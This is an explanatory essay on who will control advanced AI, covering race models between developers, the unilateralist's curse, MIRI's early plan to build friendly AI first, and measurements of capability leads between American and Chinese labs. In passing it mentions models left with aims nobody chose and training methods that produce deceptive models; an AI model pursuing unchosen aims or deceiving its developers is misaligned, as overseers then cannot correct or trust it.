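# Who will control advanced AI, and whether they will be careful and well informed

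## What counts as control, and who is being compared

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to set its training goals, decide who may use it, and change it or shut it down. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, have most of this control over today's most capable systems. Many researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. Whoever controls such systems could have more influence over the future than any company or government has ever had. They might be a group that understands the dangers and will accept delay or loss to avoid them, or people who understand the dangers less or care more about other goals.

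Advanced AI systems will probably descend from today's most capable models, known as frontier models. A frontier model takes in text, images or other data and produces text, computer code or commands to other software. Its response to an input depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets through training. During training, computers run the model on vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights towards outputs that the training goals reward. Training takes many specialised chips and a lot of money, but copying the finished weights takes very little of either. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for other purposes, and try to remove the restrictions its developer built in.

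### The parts of control

Controlling advanced AI takes more than having a model's weights. A developer also needs compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) and staff who can maintain the current model and build the next one. Control also requires the power to choose the training goals, the legal authority to do all this, and the ability to stop a release.

Different parties often hold these powers. Suppose an American company trains a model in a data centre that Amazon owns, and wants to serve foreign customers from a new data centre abroad. The company owns the weights and chose the training goals. Amazon owns the chips and could switch them off. The new data centre needs American chips too, and the US government decides whether to license their export. Amazon and the government can each obstruct the company, but neither can decide what the model is for, at least under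 the current contracts and law.

Few firms could fill Amazon's role. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. They put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of production of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Control can also move suddenly, and they mention hacking, AI systems loyal to particular people, and seizure by policy, force or coercion.

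An actor with all of these powers might still not get what it wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system also must not pull towards goals too different from those of the whole. A company can own a model's weights outright and fail to meet any of these conditions, for instance because its staff cannot tell what the model is doing during a long task, or because training left the model with aims that nobody chose.

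Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. A board may control whether a model is released but have no say in what a training team rewards day to day. The question of who will control AI is mostly about the narrower ability to control the system itself. But the wider definition shows why the holder's knowledge matters. An actor that misreads its own system lacks the accurate sensing that control requires, even if it legally owns the system.

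### Knowledge, motives and trust

The standard of comparison is a careful group, meaning people who understand the risks, will accept delay or loss to avoid them, and are accountable to others. An actor can fall short of this standard because of its ignorance, its motives, or both.

A less-informed actor is one whose estimate of an AI system's dangers or abilities is worse than the best available, even if their intentions are good. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the Google co-founder Larry Page as an example. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did much to start the field of AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend). He credits Page with good values, such as the view that it would be wrong to mistreat a mind because it runs on silicon, but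 thinks he is factually wrong to reject the idea that a very capable system could have almost any goal. Page therefore expects advanced AI to be friendly by default, and is liable to see alignment as keeping it "chained up". This description was written by an opponent in 2017, and Page might well dispute it.

MIRI fits the description too, by its own account. MIRI (2024) recalls in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders set out in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that "by far the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude too early ..."

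A differently motivated actor may understand the dangers perfectly well but gives more weight to profit, power, national advantage or ideology than the careful group does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the risk that the creators of a superintelligence might decide to build it to serve only their own select group and not humanity in general. They could do so without being mistaken about how AI works. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early essay on government AI projects, also distinguishes hostile motivations from errors of judgment, and lists risk-taking as a further danger.

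Better evidence, briefings and warnings may make a less-informed actor careful, but a differently motivated actor may learn from them only how much there is to win. It can be hard to tell the two apart, since somebody who profits from building AI quickly also has a reason to believe that doing so is safe. Experts also disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so they dispute what counts as "best available", and an actor who looks ignorant to some of them can look sensible to others.

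Being careful is also different from being trusted. Carefulness is about how a group behaves, while trust is about what other people believe about it, which depends on who those people are. Staff may trust a chief executive whom voters have never heard of, and a laboratory that the US government trusts may look to the Chinese government like an arm of the American state. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that a new project with the right grasp of alignment would essentially have to go through "trusting me or Nate Soares", a MIRI colleague. He may have been right about who had the skill, but Wei Dai objects in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group to build a world-altering AI, and that MIRI would therefore have had to break widely held ethical constraints to do it.

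### The case for a careful team going first

The plan that Wei Dai attacks began from the view that nobody could prevent advanced AI for long. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce and preferred to promote "Friendly AI", MIRI's early name for AI with benevolent goals.

The next premise was that the first AI able to improve itself might pull far ahead of all others in a short time, which Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter calls a first-mover effect. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the idea its best-known form in 2014. According to the book's description, humanity has one advantage over the machines, which is that "we get to make the first move". A project even months ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone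 else. *Superintelligence* discusses how the project might use that lead to establish a singleton, a single authority that no rival could challenge.

Those premises make the first builder important, but they do not show that the careful people must be the builders, since they could publish their methods for others to apply. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's answer, given in a discussion that October. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, was among his questioners. Yudkowsky told them that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He had never had much hope of taking safety results to a project that was about to destroy the world and making its AI safe, because he thought safety had to be built in from the ground up. The AI had to come from a project with far more concern than any he then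 saw, though it did not have to be built "in MIRI's basement". Another participant, Jacob Steinhardt, disagreed. He thought that the more technical work people do on safety in advance, the later a developer can add it.

It is unclear how firmly MIRI held to the plan. Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure, and the two agreed on a mission statement in which MIRI would build such a system only "as necessary". A commenter on Wei Dai's essay, who had about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, remembers a plan centred on technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgement of key decision-makers.

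*Superintelligence* also describes many advantages of worldwide collaboration and proposes a common good principle, under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. So Bostrom did not simply recommend a small team, but also offered a different answer to the same first-mover problem.

People kept making the argument after the plan ended. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, reports a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which pressure to slow down mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones reach advanced AI first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, the careful team is a group of countries, and the rival is an authoritarian state that could use superintelligence for conquest.

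Beyond the question of trust, Wei Dai argues that a small team could easily miss hidden safety problems. It could therefore never justify enough confidence to switch its system on, and only a reckless team would go ahead. Success would also give a few people world-altering power. One reply to the essay grants nearly all of this but defends the plan, arguing that a large, democratic, bureaucratic project would have the same faults and probably do worse. Another makes the fair point that listing a plan's faults doesn't refute it if its supporters already call it very bad and every alternative worse. The case for the plan then depends on whether anyone can stop AI development, or at least slow it for long enough to matter.

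MIRI has since changed its mind on this and now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, having lost most of its hope that technical work would succeed in time. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that the good guys should build it first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." If nobody can align a superintelligence, it makes no difference who builds one. Comparing a careful group with other actors is only worthwhile if alignment is possible and care makes it more likely. If alignment were easy enough for anyone to manage, the builders' motives would matter most, and how much they knew would matter less.

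### A concrete standard for a careful group

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and published it in May 2022. He had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). For each dimension, he described several levels, starting with a token effort.

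| Dimension | Token effort | Adequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with real power opposes the very idea of alignment | Everyone in command, including the whole governing board, knows how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas secret | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people see only what they need |
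| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the work without a non-routine effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders do not openly favour dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders commit to something like what humanity would want on fuller reflection, and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI does not simply obey the boss | A technical lead who can devise deep new safety measures has almost unlimited say |
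| Resources | Enough money, talent and compute to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The demands for secrecy and security come from a forecast by Yudkowsky. He expected that for at least a year, a project would have an AI it could not yet align well enough to protect the world, but that anyone could make lethal by removing its safeguards and running it at full power. He thought a leak during that time would be fatal. He also expected the first project to keep a veto over every later use of such powers, so he cared a lot about the values of whoever was in command. Someone who expects slower progress, or several projects at about the same level, can reasonably ask for less secrecy and a shorter lead.

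No project met this standard in 2017. He rated DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the obvious candidate on resources, and OpenAI as further behind in several respects. His assessments are now nine years old, but the six headings are still a usable checklist.

None of the six requires that outsiders be able to inspect the project or remove its leaders, but any definition of a careful group should include this kind of accountability. Yudkowsky counts it against a project if it answers to Trump, Putin or the United Nations Security Council, and he regards appealing to democratic legitimacy as self-defeating if it leaves most of the world's minds, including digital ones, without a vote. The worry about bad overseers is reasonable, but a group with no overseers can stop being careful whenever it chooses.

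### How a careful group can fail to hold control

The simplest failure is never to take the lead. Muehlhauser admitted in 2013 that few people thought a non-profit research organisation had much chance of building AI first, and MIRI never came close. In John Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky imagined a closed "Manhattan Project on an island" with hedge-fund salaries, and put its chances of happening at roughly zero. Warning people about AI may even attract competitors. Wei Dai thinks MIRI's plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race, although one person who replied doubts that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a rival. A lead can also be too short to use. In the later *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argued that a handful of cooperating projects could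 not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years after them.

A group that leads can still lose control of what it built. A spy can copy the weights, a government can take over the laboratory, or the group's own board can decide to give the model away. Because of this last risk, Yudkowsky wanted a board that would not object if the technical leaders kept measures ready to erase the disks. Whoever ends up with the model may be less careful than the group that built it.

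A group can also keep control of its model but stop being careful. This can happen when leaders leave, investors want returns, or a rival's release makes a planned delay harder to justify. Who owns the company matters a good deal here. Growth can also make a group less careful, even if nobody in it changes their mind. Yudkowsky points out that when a project with adequate secrecy merges with a laxer one, the combined project has the laxer standard. Outsiders will find a loss of care the hardest failure to notice, because the organization keeps the same name.

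Guarding against one of these failures can cause another. To lead, a group needs money and compute from investors and cloud companies, who may want a say in return. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service may require a government's help, and Yudkowsky doubted that any organization able to supply military-grade protection could also be trusted with command.

Whether a careful group ends up in control therefore depends first on whether competition favours less careful developers, how long a careful one could stay ahead, and whether companies founded to be careful stay that way. It then depends on how much control governments will take and how much they know, the chance that a small group seizes power, and the motives of those likely to gain it. Arrangements for sharing or limiting control could change all of these odds, so an overall probability has to be estimated last.

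## Check whether competition favours less careful developers

Competition can leave less careful people in control of AI even if a careful group starts out ahead. A rival that skips safety work may overtake the group, or the group may skip the work itself to stay in front. If several developers could each release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release one first, even if they aren't racing for a prize. Two short mathematical models describe how this happens, and their assumptions are simple enough to compare with what AI companies do.

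### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

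Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's s. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, its chance of success is about s − Δ, and so is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays for the follower when

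s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader wins as long as its safety level s is no higher than Δ/e. Going lower would add risk without improving its position, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if the lead Δ is at least as large as e.

A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can take precautions only up to s = 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the limit rises to s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. With a lead of 0.5 and e = 0.5, the leader can take every precaution.

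In this model the more capable team always wins, so competition makes the winner careless more than it selects a careless team. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader. So even a leader that bears no ill will has to skimp on safety if its rival hates losing.

Similarly, one badly informed rival can make a well-informed leader behave almost as if it were badly informed too. The model assumes that both teams know the odds of disaster. If the follower instead saw no danger and minded losing even slightly, it would take no precautions, and the leader could win only with a safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 80%, compared with 60% if the follower were well informed.

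### More teams and more information

To estimate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than skimping. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| Capabilities the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
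| None, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capability and µ is even higher, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

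More information also raises the risk in the table, which surprised the authors. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't react to a rival being close. But this result can change when luck is added to the model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) does this by making a small lead increase the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. Two states that learn they are close still cut corners, but two that learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless small leads nearly always decide the race. The paper quotes Albert Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

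Frontier developers publish test results for many of their models and keep other models private, so their actual situation falls between the table's bottom two rows. Whether more openness would help depends on how much a few months' lead is worth.

### Newer models of the race

The 2013 model has a single round, and a team with the highest enmity counts a disaster as no worse than defeat. Several models from 2026 drop one or both of these simplifications, and their results differ on whether racing is inevitable.

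The most hopeful result comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or public preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm's system is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone), and the firms can hold each other back without any agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. It is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a lead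 before its rival notices.

Firms will show this restraint only if they believe the danger is real. A firm that wrongly thinks the risk is low will race when a better-informed one would pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can differ in their positions and in how much harm they expect from a catastrophe. Each chooses between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm may outweigh the value of winning. Both pause if each expects enough harm. Both race if they are close together and fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In the remaining case, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races to overtake it. Competition then directly favours the less careful side. This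 happens when the laggard is close enough to have a chance of overtaking and expects little enough harm from losing control of the AI. As Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the harm they perceive, so ignorance can lead to Subversion as easily as ambition can.

A larger lead may not always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by the same team found that when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. A desperate state that is far behind has little to lose by taking the risk.

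The number of competitors matters in most of these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they spend more on speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an interview with her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

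Dziuda and her co-authors think that if one careful developer credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that rivals would slow down but finds the effect much smaller than that of a rule for everyone. In his main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers. When only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down only partially, and the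 industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan also finds, unexpectedly, that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He treats this as an ideal case because real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals read them too. Still, the result shows that the chance to be first drives the race he describes, and that removing this chance is enough to slow it.

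### How people behave in a race

Few experiments have tested whether competition favours less careful developers, and the main one gives mixed results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which 338 people played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward a step and a half and earned them more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a large prize, but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

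The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Looking at the data afterwards, the researchers found that players chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had just done so, and also when they were behind. Winners had on average been less careful than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe development was faster in the game.

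The firmest of these findings is that players copied each other. The effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the race model hurts everybody. So the experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but provides little evidence about whether a shared danger would restrain them.

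*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game, with up to five players. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and each model had its own pattern. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the game, so these results are weak evidence against the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

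### The unilateralist's curse

Less careful people can also decide the outcome when nobody is trying to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some step alone. The step would do harm, but each person independently estimates its value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

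If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 10%, the chance of at least one mistake is 27% for three people, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Repeated decisions raise the chance in the same way. If three developers each had to decide on three dangerous releases, with independent errors each time, it would be 61%.

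When several people can each release a system, the most optimistic person's estimate decides whether it is released. Suppose the true value of releasing it is −1, and people's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is then correct, but only somebody whose error is greater than +1 will go ahead. Among five people, the largest error is on average about 1.16, so the most favourable estimate is on average about +0.16. Among ten, it is about +0.54. The more people there are, the further the most optimistic of them is likely to be from the truth. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

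Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to build one, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. They may have been right, but their decision overrode that of all four governments, and nobody could reverse it. A developer would override its competitors in the same irreversible way if it published the weights of a dangerous model after they had all decided to keep theirs private.

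AI developers may be especially prone to such errors. An introduction to AI governance by AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that overconfidence is more likely when the arguments for danger are complex and theoretical and concern catastrophes that have never happened.

The curse and the race also make each other worse. The developer with the lowest estimate of the danger has the least reason to hold back, so it is likely to move fastest. In the race model, its speed then limits everyone else's precautions.

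### Correlated errors, shared information and vetoes

The figures of 41% and 65% hold only if AI developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Their staff read the same papers, use similar tests and move between companies. If all errors were shared, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. If half of each developer's 10% came from a mistake they would all make together, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead would fall from 41% to about 28% for five developers, and from 65% to about 45% for ten. Correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes a second opinion less useful, because the other developers are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

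Sharing information can help more. If developers pooled their evidence before deciding, the one with the highest estimate would learn that it was an outlier. Bostrom and colleagues show that it can even work this out alone, by estimating the system's value given that nobody else has released it. In one of their examples, each of four people should act only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent. This is correct but not very reassuring here, because the curse comes from developers who are not careful enough to allow for their own fallibility.

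Sharing information to lift the curse is in some tension with the 2013 race model, in which knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but the two involve different kinds of knowledge. Developers could tell each other that a training method produces deceptive models without revealing how close they are to a more capable model. In practice the two kinds may be hard to separate, since a report on what a new model did wrong usually reveals something about what it can do.

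Giving every member of a group a veto reverses the problem, because any member can then block a good release. If each of five members had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a release, the chance that all five would wrongly approve a bad one is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one would wrongly block a good one is 41%. With a majority vote, the chance of each error is less than 1%. AI developers have no vote or veto over each other's releases. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and governments can obstruct a developer, but they may know less about its systems than it does.

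The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the opposite case, that acting without everybody's consent is more often good than harmful. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past institutions may have held individuals back too much for other reasons. The objection is strongest where society can undo a mistake, so it is about as weak as it could be for the release of a superintelligence that nobody can control.

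### When safety helps a developer win

Both models assume that caution is a sacrifice, or at least brings no reward. In the race model, a team loses one point of score for each point of safety. If it loses k points instead, the same derivation gives s = Δ/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, halving the loss to k = 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. At k = 0.25 the chance is 20%, and at k = 0.2 the leader can adopt complete safety. If safety makes a team more competitive, k is negative and no team has a reason to skimp on it.

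Some safety work seems to pay for itself. A business that puts a chatbot in front of its customers doesn't want it to insult them or give bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies, which lose money when the AI makes mistakes. In the model, competition makes the firms that deploy the AI invest more in safety than would be best for their industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

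Staff could have a similar effect. Good researchers are scarce, so a developer loses some of its capability if they leave because they think it is reckless. But researchers may equally prefer the developer with the most compute or the most valuable shares, and they would then tend to join the leader, however careful it is.

Slowing down may also delay a laboratory less than one would expect. In Gan's example, a laboratory that cuts the share of its compute going to capability research from 50% to 25% takes about 22 months instead of 18 to reach the same point. The delay is only four months because the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so it does the later, harder work with more chips. Whether it can accept that delay depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

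The commercial argument is weak because customers reward only the safety they can see. Tsoy is right to exclude catastrophic risks from the model. A customer notices a rude chatbot within a day, but can't easily tell whether a developer has tested a new system for dangerous aims, or has delayed training a stronger one until it understands the last. A developer can therefore have an excellent safety reputation with its customers and still skimp on these expensive precautions. A catastrophe would also harm people who never bought anything. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows that there may be some profit in safe AI, but warns that fierce competition distorts the calculation. So k is probably low or negative for everyday reliability and high for the precautions that matter most for superintelligence.

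### Signs that a real race fits the models

The race model's clearest prediction is that a leading developer will be more careful when its lead is larger. The model fits if the developer shortens its tests or weakens its written commitments whenever a rival catches up, and does more safety work when it pulls away. If its lead grows and it becomes no more careful, competition isn't the main reason for its carelessness, and its motives or beliefs deserve more attention. Another sign of competitive pressure is that a developer first drops the precautions that take months and keeps those that customers notice.

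Developers' statements about their rivals are some evidence of enmity. A company or government that describes a rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe is expressing enmity close to e = 1, the most dangerous setting in the 2013 model. It may be exaggerating to win support, so its willingness to share technology or accept inspections is better evidence than its statements.

Developers might also ask for limits on everyone while continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea. We would expect this from companies that prefer a slower race but won't slow down alone. But critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits, and the executives' statements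 are consistent with that explanation too. Seeing whether the companies accept rules that hurt their business would help tell the two explanations apart. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed the same month, is a weak test because, as Gan notes, it requires safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

One can check for the unilateralist's curse by comparing developers' estimates of the danger with the order in which they act. If the developer with the lowest published estimate is usually the first to release a new and risky kind of system, the curse is probably affecting releases. If developers showed each other their test results beforehand and sometimes cancelled a release because of what a competitor had found, that would be evidence against the curse. If one developer delayed a system for safety reasons and its rivals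 then delayed theirs, that would be good evidence against the bleaker race models, especially if the first company lost few customers because of the delay.

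## Estimate how long a careful developer could stay ahead

In the race model, a careful leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. At the end of 2026 that lead would be short. The best models from the top American companies are within about three months of one another. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, are roughly three to eight months behind them, depending on the test. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become far more valuable. It could also disappear in a day if somebody steals or publishes the leader's model.

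### Measuring a lead

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap, because it requires no forecast. But a developer that wants to hold back a dangerous system needs to know the forward-looking gap, because that is how long it can pause before a rival catches up.

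The two can differ a lot. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Anthropic had by then made a large advance with Claude Mythos Preview, which it launched in April for selected organisations only. That advance did not affect the backward-looking gap, which depends only on when the leader passed the follower's level. By extending the trends of Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, scaling01 estimated that they would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its launch, with a range of about 6.5 to 12.5 months.

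A gap also grows between releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, equalled a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released in the 29 days since. Release dates also don't show what developers have in private. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch.

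To put models that took different tests on one scale, researchers borrow a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In spring 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

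Raw scores can make the same gap look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But on an easy test, two models can both score close to 100% even if one is much better. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 100% and 97% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, but 78% and 44% on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private.

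### The leading American companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The highest score had been 150 in August 2025, so it had risen by about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, Google was a little over two months behind.

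Even the order of the three companies is uncertain, because Epoch AI's error ranges for recent models are often about ten points wide. Positions also change quickly. In early September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157, a level OpenAI had reached in March. At the end of September, Google released Argon to its first partners and closed most of the gap.

A careful developer among these three therefore can't count on a lead of more than two or three months over its nearest rival, and may have no lead at all. If the other two were also careful, it would only need to stay ahead of the companies trailing all three, so it would have more time.

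### Chinese and open-weight models

The gap between American and Chinese models is now almost the same as the gap between closed and open-weight ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. This is partly due to policy. *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, in contrast to American companies' bet on computing power.

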